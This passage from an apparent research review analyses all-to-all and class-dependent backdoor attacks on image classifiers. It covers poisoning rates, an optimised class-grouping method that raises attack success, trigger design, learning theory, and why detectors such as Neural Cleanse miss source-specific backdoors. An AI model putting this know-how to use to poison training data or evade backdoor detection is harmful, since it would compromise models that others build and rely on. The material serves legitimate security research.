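Early all-to-all results fit this account, although nobody designed them to test it. The 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues succeeded on over 99% of triggered digits, and networks classify clean digits almost perfectly. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) used a generator that makes a different trigger for each picture. Its all-to-all attack succeeded on 98.5% of digits, 98.1% of traffic signs and 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images, each about one point below the network's clean accuracy.

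When clean accuracy and the success rate are both close to 100%, it is hard to tell whether one limits the other. Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, gives a better test because ordinary networks get many of its pictures wrong. *LIRA Learnable Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attacks* (Doan, 2021) compared two attacks on it and on three easier datasets. The attacks were WaNet, which warps the picture, and LIRA, which trains a generator to add an invisible pattern computed from each picture.

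| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | All-to-one success | All-to-all success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | WaNet | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| MNIST (digits) | LIRA | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | WaNet | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | LIRA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 58% | 99% | 58% |
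| Tiny ImageNet | LIRA | 58% | 100% | 59% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the all-to-one triggers work on nearly every picture, including the roughly 40% that the network misclassifies. The all-to-all triggers work on about the same share of pictures as the network classifies correctly. Doan remarks that all-to-all attacks are harder when a dataset has many labels. But the number of labels seems to matter less than how well the network tells them apart, because all-to-all attacks succeed more often on the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

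LIRA's attack success rate is one point above clean accuracy on two datasets. That could be rounding, but LIRA could also exceed clean accuracy through its trigger pattern. Its generator computes the pattern from the image and trains together with the classifier, so the pattern can carry information about the class. The generator still has to get that information from the image, so it has little room to do better than the classifier.

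A network can also fall short of the ceiling, as WaNet's all-to-all attack does with 95% success on digits. The network recognises 99% of clean digits, and the all-to-one version works on 99% of triggered ones, so neither recognising the digit nor detecting the trigger looks difficult on its own. Warping may make thin pen strokes harder to recognise, or the network may have trouble combining the two steps.

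These attackers controlled the training. LIRA's algorithm trains on both a clean and a triggered version of every picture it samples, so a shortage of poisoned samples is unlikely to have lowered the attack's success rate.

Later papers treat the same numbers as a weakness of the attacks. *Impart* (2024) calls all-to-all success rates unsatisfactory because WaNet reaches 99.56% on CIFAR-10 with one target class but only 94% when all ten classes are targets. If clean accuracy limits the all-to-all success rate, 94% is close to the most that WaNet could achieve with that network, and a better classifier would raise the rate more than a better trigger would.

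*BAN* (2024), a paper on defences, reports results for three all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 before any defence is applied. A WaNet version had 91.9% success and 93.6% clean accuracy, and an input-aware version had 90.6% and 93.0%. The third attack, Bpp, which reduces the number of colours in the picture, had the highest clean accuracy, 94.5%, but the lowest success, 84.7%. This gap of about ten points between accuracy and success is too large for ordinary class confusion to explain. Changing the colours of the whole picture may remove detail that the network needs to recognise the class, but this is a guess.

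In all these cases the evidence is a match between two averages. If the two-step account is right, the attack should also fail mostly on pictures whose clean versions the network gets wrong. When it fails on triggered cats, the network should mostly label them as frogs, the target for dogs, because it tends to mistake cats for dogs. Anyone with a backdoored network could check both predictions by sorting its errors by class.

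### The white square at 5% poisoning

Wang and colleagues' November 2025 attack is closer to the idealised case, because its trigger is a fixed white square and the attacker only supplies data. Their clean ResNet-18 was 91.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the backdoored networks they checked, at poisoning rates up to 1%, were within half a percentage point of that. They also measured attack success at a poisoning rate of 5%, using random groups for X = 2 and 5 and the cyclic rule for X = 10.

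The all-to-one rule succeeded 97.4% of the time, which gives a rough estimate of how often the network detects the square. If class recognition is 91.7% accurate and the two steps fail independently, the cyclic rule should succeed 0.974 × 0.917 = 89.3% of the time. When classes are randomly divided into groups of equal size, mistaking a class for another in the same group is harmless. With two groups (X = 2), each class shares its group with four of the other nine, so 44% of mistakes are harmless and the network picks the right group 95.4% of the time.

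| X | Success predicted by the two-step account | Success measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.9% | 89.2% | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 90.2% | 87.6% | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 89.3% | 86.7% | 2.6 points |

The account predicts the correct order and explains most of the drop from 97.4%, but its predictions are about three points too high each time. The gap may come from the assumed group sizes, or from clean accuracy being slightly lower at 5% poisoning than at the rates Wang and colleagues checked. A more interesting possibility is that the network recognises the class less well when the square is present, because the same weights now have to implement two rules.

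The attack succeeds much less often at small poisoning rates, such as 43.8% of the time for the cyclic rule with 100 poisoned samples. The same network recognises over 90% of clean pictures, so recognition errors cannot explain the low success. At that rate, it has evidently not learned the second step for many pictures.

### Choosing which classes share a target

If the trigger depends on class features, the attacker's choice of mapping should change the success rate even when the trigger and the number of poisoned samples stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual cyclic or random mapping with one built from the data:

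1. Train a separate network, the *surrogate*, on clean data.
2. Average the surrogate's representations over the pictures of each class, which gives each class a position, and measure the distances between the positions.
3. Sort the classes into X groups with K-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together.
4. Give each group a different target class, chosen so that the distances from all classes to their targets add up to as much as possible.

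The third step groups similar classes, and the fourth sends each group far away. The table shows the average percentage-point gain in success over the usual mappings on a ResNet-18. The averages cover poisoning rates up to 1% on CIFAR-10 and up to 5% on the other two datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Few groups | Half as many groups as classes | One group per class |
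|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (X = 2) | 9.2 (X = 5) | 5.8 (X = 10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (X = 10) | 17.5 (X = 50) | 5.7 (X = 100) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 22.0 (X = 20) | 14.0 (X = 100) | 6.4 (X = 200) |

The Tiny ImageNet averages leave out the lowest rate, 0.5%, at which neither mapping produced a working backdoor.

In the last column every class is its own group, so the gain must come only from the choice of targets. That gain is about six points on all three datasets, so the larger gains with few groups on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet come mostly from grouping.

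An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, supports this division. Wang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 2.5%. At X = 20, replacing the similar groups with random ones lowered success by 23.8 points, while replacing the distant targets with random ones lowered it by only 0.8. At X = 100, random targets lowered success by 7.1 points and random groups by less than one point. With one class per group, the similar and random groupings are the same method, so the difference between them is a useful measure of the noise between runs.

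The two-step account explains why grouping helps so much. If a 100-class network recognises 75% of pictures correctly and the classes are split into ten random groups of ten, a mistaken class has a 9% chance of being in the right group, so the network finds the right group 77% of the time. If similar classes share a group and 80% of the mistakes stay inside it, the network finds the right group 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that ignoring mistakes within the right group could by itself produce a gain of the size Wang and colleagues measured.

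Their own explanation, that the boundary around similar classes is simpler, is compatible with this one, and both rely on class features. The two differ in what should happen as the attacker adds poisoned data. An advantage in learning speed should fade, while the benefit of forgiven mistakes should remain.

Uneven group sizes could also account for part of the gain. K-means does not make groups equal, and in the X = 2 example a model can reach 70% success using the square alone, compared with 50% if the groups were equal. Unless the random groups were just as uneven, some of the gain at small X comes from a rule that depends less on the class.

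Wang and colleagues also tested group quality directly. They trained networks with 200 random mappings on CIFAR-10, at X = 2 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and scored each grouping with the silhouette coefficient. For each class, this compares a, the average distance to the other classes in its group, with b, the average distance to the classes in the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

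The average over the ten classes is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart. Its correlation with attack success was 0.514, so group quality accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success between mappings. Most random groupings scored low, which fits the generally weak results of random mappings.

The useful groups also don't depend much on which network is used to define them. Wang and colleagues built mappings for X = 5 from surrogate networks with other architectures and training methods, and the success rate on the victim network changed by at most 3.3 points, usually by less than one. An attacker who knows only the data can therefore find a good mapping, presumably because the same classes are similar to each other in different networks.

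### Choosing distant targets

Unlike the cyclic rule, the mapping that the method found for X = 10 swaps classes in five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and deer, bird and truck, cat and ship, frog and horse. Eight of the ten classes cross between animals and vehicles, compared with two under the cyclic rule. A fixed shift could move only one class of each pair to the other, so the swaps still require a class-dependent effect.

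When every class has its own target, distant targets raise attack success by about six points. This gain must come from how well training teaches the second step, mapping the recognized class to its target. The recognition ceiling cannot explain it, because if the network mistakes a triggered cat for a dog, the attack fails whether cats should have become deer or ships.

The earlier arithmetic on class scores suggests the opposite result, because a network that gives clean cats a high dog score needs only a small boost to classify a cat as a dog and a much larger one to classify it as a ship. Wang and colleagues attribute the actual result to overlap between the features of nearby source and target classes, which interferes with learning the backdoor.

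This interference could arise from the weight updates, in which a clean picture lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to its probability. The model already gives clean cats a noticeable dog probability, so when poisoned cats raise the dog score, the score also rises somewhat for clean cats, and their updates immediately lower it. Clean cats have almost no ship probability, so the ship score can rise a good deal on cat features before their updates lower it much. This would make ships the easier target, provided the trigger can raise the ship score by the larger amount needed.

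The direct evidence for distance is weaker than for grouping. In all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, the correlation between success and the total distance to the targets was 0.416, which Wang and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. A correlation of that size is not significant at the usual 5% level only if it was calculated from about 22 mappings or fewer, so they either tested far fewer mappings than the 200 they used for grouping or used "significant" loosely.

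The gain is also modest in places. In another test at the same poisoning rate, two versions of the method that measure distance differently succeeded 77.4% and 77.8% of the time at X = 10, compared with 75.9% for the cyclic rule, and results varied by one to two points between runs. The consistent gains at X = K on three datasets are stronger evidence than either of these results.

### When the trigger encodes the target

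*WaNet* (2021) attributes the lower success rate of its all-to-all attack, which was 78.58% at its lowest, to the target label varying from input to input. But a varying target is not enough to cause the drop, because other backdoors with far more targets work much better. In those attacks, the trigger determines the target.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that can make a model classify any picture as any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran clean pictures through a surrogate network and reduced the representations to 30 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the classes. Each class then got a 30-bit code, where a bit is 1 if the class average is above the overall average in that direction. To target a class, the attacker stamps its code on the picture as a small black-and-white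 grid.

They compared this with a baseline that gives each target its own random coloured pattern. Both used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the poisoned images came at random from all classes.

| Poisoned samples | Share of training set | Success, coded grids | Success, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

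With 2,000 samples, each target has only two poisoned pictures. The network classified about 69% of clean pictures correctly, so the coded grids succeeded on many pictures it could not recognise. All-to-all attacks on Tiny ImageNet, with a fifth as many targets, never had a success rate more than a point above clean accuracy. This difference is consistent with how much information each trigger carries. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about ten bits, and the coded grids supply all of them, while a single white square under an all-to-all rule supplies none.

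The random patterns complicate the claim that many targets are easy. They also encode the target, yet they failed almost completely until the attacker supplied eight samples per class. Schneider and colleagues found that the network learned them only late in training, when it began to overfit. Having many targets does require more poisoned samples if the network has to learn each trigger separately. This requirement does not limit the final success rate, since the random patterns worked every time once learned. The coded grids stopped at 95.7% because 30 bits did not separate all the classes.

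The coded grids need few samples because targets with similar features share parts of their code. Schneider and colleagues gave 100 classes one poisoned picture each and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As that amount increased, the success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. Wang and colleagues also used the similarity between classes, but did so by giving similar source classes the same target. In both cases, the network has less to learn because it can treat related classes alike.

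Doan and colleagues made the same kind of backdoor with a generator that takes the target class as an input and adds a faint pattern for it. They report success rates of 100% in several experiments, though their attacker controls training. They point out that the name "all-to-all" overstates the attack, since it can only send each true class to one fixed target.

### Triggers that cover the whole picture

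If all-to-all and all-to-X triggers depend on the class features, triggers that damage those features should work less well. Wang and colleagues compared five triggers on CIFAR-10 at X = 5. The white square, a square of random pixels and a pattern in the four corners each replace a small area of the picture. The other two change the whole picture, one by mixing in 20% random noise and the other by adding a faint wave.

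The three local triggers succeeded about 90% of the time and the two whole-picture triggers less than 80%. Wang and colleagues explain that the noise and the wave interfere with the features the network needs to recognise the source class, while a small patch leaves those features almost intact. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.1%, but 1% was probably meant, because elsewhere it reports that the white square succeeded 73.0% of the time at a rate of 0.2% and 87.7% at 1%.

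The explanation is reasonable, but some of the gap that Wang and colleagues found probably arises because blended triggers seem to be harder to learn in general. Schneider and colleagues found a similar gap with triggers that encode the target, so the network has no need to recognise the source class. They compared a patch with coloured blocks blended over the whole picture. With 2,000 poisoned samples, the patch succeeded 80.1% of the time and the blended version 0.4%. With 5,000 samples, the rates were 95.5% and 74.9%.

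Running the same five triggers under the all-to-one rule at the same poisoning rate would separate the two effects. Any greater loss for the blended triggers at X = 5 than at X = 1 would then measure how much they disturb class recognition.

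## Why class-dependent backdoors need more poisoned samples

At a poisoning rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10, an attacker has 100 poisoned pictures. Under the all-to-one rule, the network learns a single association, between the white square and the label "airplane", from all 100. Under the cyclic all-to-all rule, it has to learn ten associations, such as labelling triggered cats "deer" and triggered trucks "airplane", so each gets only ten pictures.

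An all-to-all backdoor might need more poisoned pictures because they are split among more associations, leaving fewer for each (*dilution*). Another possible reason is *delay*, since the square in an all-to-all backdoor gains influence only once the network has class features to combine it with. Dilution would affect any backdoor with many targets, while delay should affect only backdoors in which the trigger's effect depends on the class of the input.

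### Success against the number of poisoned pictures

The table shows the success rates Wang and colleagues measured with the white square on a ResNet-18. They used random groups for X from 2 to 9 and the cyclic rule for X = 10. The second column assumes groups of equal size.

| X | Poisoned pictures per target at 0.2% | Success at 0.2% (100 pictures) | Success at 0.5% (250 pictures) | Success at 5% (2,500 pictures) |
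|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all-to-one) | 100 | 87.8% | – | 97.4% |
| 2 | 50 | below 72% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 20 | 50.7% | – | 87.6% |
| 10 (all-to-all) | 10 | 43.8% | 75.9% | 86.7% |

At a 0.2% poisoning rate, attacks succeed less often when the trigger alone supplies fewer bits about the target. This result can't show whether the cause is the missing information or the smaller number of poisoned pictures per target. With X targets, the class has to supply log2(X) bits and each target gets 100/X pictures, so both change whenever X does. Each source class has about ten poisoned pictures regardless of X.

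At 0.5%, the order is already less clear. Success was 78.9% for X = 4, 74.8% for X = 6, 74.7% for X = 8 and 75.9% for X = 10, and results varied by about two to three points between runs. Beyond X = 6, increasing X did not make the backdoor measurably harder to plant.

The gap between the all-to-one and all-to-all rules shrinks from 44 points to 11 as the poisoning rate rises from 0.2% to 5%. Class confusion accounts for part of the gap at both rates. The two-step calculation predicts 80.5% success for the all-to-all rule at 0.2% and 89.3% at 5%. The measured success rate is 37 points below the prediction at 0.2% and less than three points below it at 5%. Extra poison therefore removes nearly all of the shortfall from incomplete learning, but not the class confusion. The all-to-all curve lies to the right of the all-to-one curve and levels off lower, so the need for more poison and the lower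 success rate are separate effects.

The same figures suggest that the all-to-all backdoor needs perhaps three times as many poisoned pictures as the all-to-one backdoor. With 100 poisoned pictures, the all-to-one backdoor reaches 90% of the success rate it has at 5% poisoning. The all-to-all backdoor reaches 88% of its own rate at 5% with 250. Ten unrelated backdoors that each needed 100 pictures would need 1,000. The ten class pairs probably share some of the learning, since one detector for the square can serve all of them and the clean pictures already teach the class features. This estimate depends on a few points from separate experiments, and the success rates at 5% may not be the highest possible.

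The choice of classes that share a target also changes the number of pictures needed. With the mapping that Wang and colleagues optimised for X = 5, success rose as follows:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Success, optimised mapping, X = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 73.0% |
| 0.4% | 200 | 83.1% |
| 0.6% | 300 | 85.3% |
| 0.8% | 400 | 86.4% |
| 1% | 500 | 87.7% |

Going from 100 to 200 poisoned pictures adds ten points, and going from 200 to 500 adds less than five. With 500 pictures, the optimised mapping matches what random groups achieved with 2,500, although X is the same. The number of targets alone therefore does not determine how many poisoned pictures an attacker needs.

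### When the poison is too thin, or too thick

On Tiny ImageNet, both the usual and the optimised mappings failed at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the extremely low rate. The dataset has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, so the attacker had 500 poisoned pictures, or 2.5 per class. But on CIFAR-10, the attacker had 25 poisoned pictures per class at the same rate, and the cyclic rule reached 76% success.

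The number of poisoned pictures per target does not explain the failure either. The smallest X in the Tiny ImageNet experiments was 20, which gives each target 25 poisoned pictures, as many as in the cyclic rule on CIFAR-10 at 0.5%. But those 25 pictures come from about ten classes, and two or three from each may be too few for the network to learn that all ten share a target. Tiny ImageNet is also a harder task, and the networks in earlier attacks on it classified only about 58% of clean pictures correctly. An all-to-one backdoor with the same 500 pictures would show how much of the failure comes from the dataset, but the experiment covered only X = 20, 100 and 200.

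Two poisoned images per target class can be enough if the trigger itself encodes the target, as in the coded grids that Schneider and colleagues used on ImageNet.

Adding poisoned samples does not always make a backdoor more effective. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapted an all-to-one attack to the all-to-all rule on recordings of hand gestures. The attack succeeded 63.9% of the time, with a spread of 15 points between runs. Doubling the poisoning rate cut success to 11.8%, close to the 9% expected from guessing among the dataset's 11 gestures, which the paper calls counterintuitive. A second attack, which uses a changing trigger, failed completely under the all-to-all rule. One possible cause of the drop is that poisoned samples under an all-to-all rule also contradict the clean labels, which weakens the class features the backdoor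 depends on. The large spread between runs suggests that training was already unstable at the lower poisoning rate.

A source-specific backdoor with one source class avoids dilution because every poisoned picture trains the model on the same source-target pair. Tang and colleagues found that 200 poisoned pictures were enough on traffic signs. The extra samples a source-specific backdoor needs are mainly the cover samples that keep it confined to its source class.

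### How fast a network fits the poisoned pictures

Training loss shows more directly how hard the poisoned pictures are to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time, and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned pictures separately. For all nine attacks, the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss in the first few epochs. For six, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were one that uses a faint wave pattern and two that work through the network's internal features.

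Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the direct link between the trigger and a single target class. Clean pictures include hard examples that take many epochs to fit, whereas all poisoned pictures contain the same easy clue. They also found that the poisoned loss fell faster at higher poisoning rates. This is evidence that having few poisoned examples slows learning even when the trigger alone decides the label, so dilution can have this effect without any contribution from delay.

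The poisoned training loss does not always fall quickly, even with one target. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found cases with the BadNets attack in which this loss was no lower than the clean loss, although the attack's success rate on test pictures was far higher than the network's accuracy on clean ones. This can happen because a few confident mistakes can greatly raise the average loss. If 95 poisoned pictures have a loss of 0.01 each and five have a loss of 8, the average is 0.41, even though the network gives the attacker's label to 95% of them.

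Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for several values of X and saw the rapid fall only at X = 1. The poisoned pictures' advantage shrank as X grew, and at X = 10 their loss was higher than that of the clean pictures.

Some of this reversal follows from the labels. Suppose that early in training a network recognises cats fairly well but does not yet react to the square. It gives any cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.033 for each of the other nine classes, including "deer". The loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 on a clean cat and −ln 0.033 = 3.4 on a triggered cat labelled "deer", which is higher than the 2.3 it would be if the network guessed evenly. So as the network learns the class features, the poisoned pictures become harder to fit until it also learns to combine those features with the square.

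The same thing would happen to poisoned pictures under the all-to-one rule if the network ignored the square. But under that rule, the network can learn the square during the first epochs, while the class features are still weak, so the loss on poisoned pictures never rises much.

The curves therefore fit with delay, but dilution could also produce them. The experiments they accompany use a 5% poisoning rate, so each class has 250 triggered pictures and about 4,750 clean ones. A network would fit a rule with 250 examples more slowly than one with 4,750, even if the rules were equally simple. Checking whether the poisoned loss starts to fall only after the clean loss has fallen would be more informative than comparing the heights of the two losses.

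### What theory predicts for XOR-like rules

This delay has a counterpart in the theory of how neural networks learn. Researchers usually study inputs made of d independent random coordinates, with labels that depend on only a few of them. They ask how the number of training examples must grow with d for gradient descent to find those few.

A classifier with two classes shows the connection. Let C be +1 or −1 for the two classes, let T be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the label also be +1 or −1. The two rules are then

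all-to-one, target +1: label = C + T − T·C

all-to-all: label = C − 2·T·C

The all-to-one formula contains T by itself, so a network can reduce its loss by detecting the square before it can recognise either class. In the all-to-all formula, T appears only multiplied by C. Averaged over the two classes, the label is zero whether or not the square is present, so detecting the square alone does not reduce the loss.

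Products like T·C are hard to find because a network at the start of training has to be sensitive to both factors at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty with a number called the *leap*. To calculate it, write the label as a sum of products of coordinates, put the products in the most favourable order, and count how many new coordinates each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts. For example:

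- z1 + z1·z2 + z1·z2·z3 has leap 1, because each product adds one new coordinate.
- z1·z2·z3 has leap 3, because the network has to find all three coordinates together.

They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch, needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d when the leap is 1 or 2, and to d^(k−1) when the leap is a larger number k. Each step uses a new example, so SGD needs as many examples as steps. With d = 100, that is on the order of 100 steps for leap 1 or 2, 10,000 for leap 3 and a million for leap 4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for some functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure.

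Class-dependent backdoors need more poisoned samples because their initial training signal is weaker. At the start of training, the gradient for a product of k coordinates is weaker than for a single coordinate by a factor of about d^((k−1)/2). With d = 100, it is ten times weaker for a product of two coordinates and a thousand times weaker for a product of four.

A network learns a product of coordinates more easily once it has found some of them. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 input coordinates on a sum of four products. The products contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, and each included all the coordinates in the one before. The error fell in stages, staying flat until the network found the next group of coordinates and then dropping.

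An all-to-all backdoor has the same favourable structure. The network learns the term C from clean pictures, after which the product T·C adds only one new coordinate, so the leap is 1. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that, apart from some special cases, a two-layer network can learn such functions with a number of examples proportional to d. The network should therefore learn the class features first and then the backdoor, without a steep rise in the number of examples.

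This order depends on having many clean pictures. If a share p of the pictures carries the trigger, the average label of a picture from class +1 is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.2%, this average is 0.996, so the class alone predicts the label almost perfectly. At p = 50%, it is zero, so the term C disappears on average and leaves pure XOR, which has leap 2.

Even pure XOR does not need very many training examples when it involves only two coordinates. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network with ordinary training can learn it from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d, where d is the number of input coordinates. While the weights are still small, many neurons change independently, and a few come to detect the relevant features. This takes time, but only a few neurons need to detect the features because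 the weights in both layers then grow together and amplify those neurons.

The *information exponent* describes the same kind of difficulty for labels that depend on one direction in the input. It is 1 if the label rises or falls on average along that direction, 2 if the average effect is zero but the label varies with the square of the position along it, and higher if only more complicated patterns remain. The product of two features has exponent 2, because x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) summarises the result that ordinary SGD needs roughly d steps for exponents 1 and 2, and d^(k−1) steps for a larger exponent k.

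Those sample requirements apply to training that uses each example once. A backdoored network is trained on the same pictures many times. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained for 100 epochs. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), reusing batches with suitable settings reduces the number of samples needed to nearly d for any label that is a polynomial of the relevant direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that transforming the labels can have the same effect.

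The theory therefore suggests that a network should learn an all-to-one trigger straight away and an all-to-all trigger after the class features. The number of examples needed should grow at about the same rate with d in both cases, so the theory does not predict a large difference in sample size. This agrees with the estimate that the all-to-all rule on CIFAR-10 needs about three times as many poisoned samples, but the theory cannot produce that figure. It leaves out constant factors, and a factor of three could easily be one of them. It also assumes independent coordinates that take both values equally often, whereas a trigger appears in a tiny share of the pictures and no single pixel identifies a class.

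Seddik and Seddik derive how strong a trigger must be for a given share of poisoned data, but only for a single target class. Their result would change under an all-to-all rule. If an attacker added the trigger to equal shares of both clouds of points in their model and swapped the labels, the labels of points far along the trigger direction would average to zero. Neither a linear weight nor a squared measurement along that direction would then reduce the loss, so the detector they describe would not form. Training would have to find a direction that combines the trigger with the difference between the classes.

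### How to separate dilution from delay

Comparing rules at a fixed poisoning rate cannot separate the two causes, because raising X changes both. The CIFAR-10 experiments use about the same number of poisoned pictures from each source class for every X, but they don't include a comparison with the same number of pictures per target.

A simple test would compare an all-to-one backdoor with 25 poisoned pictures to an all-to-all backdoor with 250, so that each target has 25. The all-to-all result is already known to be 75.9%, about 88% of the rate at 5% poisoning. If the all-to-one backdoor also reached about 88% of its own maximum, dilution alone could explain the difference between the rules. If it came much closer to its maximum, the all-to-all rule would need more poisoned pictures for some reason besides dilution, as the delay explanation predicts. If it did much worse, the ten pairs in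 the all-to-all backdoor would have to be reinforcing each other, most likely by training a shared detector for the square. This could hide a real delay, because the all-to-all network sees ten times as many squares.

A better control would therefore use ten triggers, one for each target, and put each on pictures from all ten classes. With 100 poisoned pictures, each target would get ten, as in the all-to-all backdoor, but each trigger would predict its label from the start. If the control succeeded much more often than the all-to-all backdoor, which succeeded 43.8% of the time, then after allowing for class confusion, the difference would measure how much depending on the class lowers the success rate. A similar success rate would be harder to interpret, because the control network has to learn to detect ten triggers and the all-to-all network only one.

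No published experiment appears to make this comparison at low poisoning rates. Wang and colleagues compared all-to-X backdoors with a multi-trigger attack that uses a patch of different brightness for each target, with 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets. But they did so at a 5% poisoning rate, where the all-to-all rule has nearly caught up, and they reported the success rates left after a defence, which do not show how easily the network learned the backdoors.

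The random patterns that Schneider and colleagues used on ImageNet failed with five poisoned pictures per target and worked with eight, which shows how strong dilution can be on its own. The all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 used ten pictures per target, which is near that threshold, so dilution could explain much of its low success. The two datasets and triggers are too different to support a firmer conclusion.

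Truong and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned images when they compared backdoors with one source class and with many. But the trigger alone predicted the label in both versions, so we can learn little from the result about how many more poisoned samples a backdoor needs when it depends on both the trigger and the class. Any comparison also has to keep the trigger fixed, as another of their tests shows. On CIFAR-10, a wave pattern over the whole image was extremely effective when images carrying it replaced only 2% of the target class, while a square in a random position was moderately successful even at impractically high poisoning rates.

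An experimenter could use pre-training to test for delay without changing the number of pictures. One network would train on clean CIFAR-10 until it recognises the classes, then continue on the poisoned set. A second network would start on the poisoned set from random weights. Both would see the same 100 poisoned pictures. If the square is slow to gain influence because the class features are missing, pre-training should improve the all-to-all backdoor more than the all-to-one backdoor. If the shortage of pictures is the whole cause, pre-training should help both backdoors by about the same amount.

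## Why the trigger leaves weaker traces

A defender usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, so detection methods look for side effects. Common side effects are a small pattern that moves every picture to one label, predictions that stay the same when the defender alters the picture, neurons that only the backdoor uses, and a separate cluster of pictures in the representations of the target class. A standalone trigger feature produces all of these because it acts on any picture, regardless of class features. If the trigger works only together with class features, these traces should weaken.

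Tang and colleagues ran several detection methods on both all-to-one and source-specific backdoors. The table shows the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flags when the defender sets it to catch 95% of the backdoored ones. SentiNet and STRIP examine one picture at a time, so for them the table shows the share of clean pictures. A method that flagged at random would wrongly flag 95% of the clean ones.

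| Method | What it looks for | GTSRB, all-to-one | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, all-to-one | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Small universal pattern | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SentiNet | Effect of pasting a region onto other pictures | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | Predictions that survive blending | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Activation Clustering | Two clusters in one class | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
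| SCAn | Two groups, judged against other classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

The source-specific networks learned from 800 poisoned and 400 cover samples on GTSRB, and from 1,000 poisoned and 1,500 cover samples on CIFAR-10. The choice of trigger does not explain why these backdoors are harder to detect than all-to-one backdoors. The trigger that was hardest to detect in the source-specific networks was a two-by-two-pixel box in the centre of the picture, and the older methods detected it when it was used in an all-to-one backdoor.

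### The smallest pattern that works on every picture

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to a whole set of clean pictures. An ordinary label needs a large pattern, because the pattern must outweigh the features of every other class. The target of an all-to-one backdoor needs only a pattern about the size of the white square. The method flags any label whose pattern is abnormally small. Its anomaly index is the distance between a label's pattern size and the median size, divided by the typical distance from the median, and the usual cut-off is 2.

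Under a source-specific rule, the square makes the network classify cats, but not frogs, as the target class, so the square alone cannot be the pattern that moves both. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 source-specific networks on traffic signs, using 32 triggers for each of the 43 target classes. Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target labels, a recall of 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 clean labels, so only 2.8% of its flags were correct. Random flags would be correct 2.3% of the time, since one label in 43 is a target.

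This failure is also evidence about how the networks carry out the rule. Under the fixed shift worked out earlier, a triggered frog would be halfway to being classified as an airplane, and a search that started from the trigger would need only half the usual push. The target label should still stand out a little, but Neural Cleanse flagged 6.5% of target labels and 5.4% of clean ones, which are nearly the same. Trained networks may therefore confine the trigger's effect more sharply than a fixed shift would. The evidence is weak because the method measures the size of a pattern in pixels, not its effect on the scores.

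In another test, Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five networks whose triggers worked on different shares of all pictures. The more pictures the trigger worked on, the smaller the pattern Neural Cleanse reconstructed, and at about 50% the pattern was small enough to count as an outlier. The network trained with one poisoned class of sign and no cover samples was just past that point, so Neural Cleanse may still detect the backdoor when an attacker poisons a single class without cover samples.

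Wang and colleagues found the same loss of signal in all-to-X backdoors. At X = 1 the target's pattern was much smaller than those of the other nine classes. At higher values of X all ten patterns were about the same size, and the method classified the network as clean. With two targets and poisoning rates between 0.2% and 0.6%, an average of 30% to 45% of attacks still succeeded after the defender tried to remove the backdoor, but the spread between runs was about 30 points or more because the defence sometimes worked. This variation is plausible for random groupings, since a lopsided grouping sends most classes to a single target and is therefore close to all-to-one.

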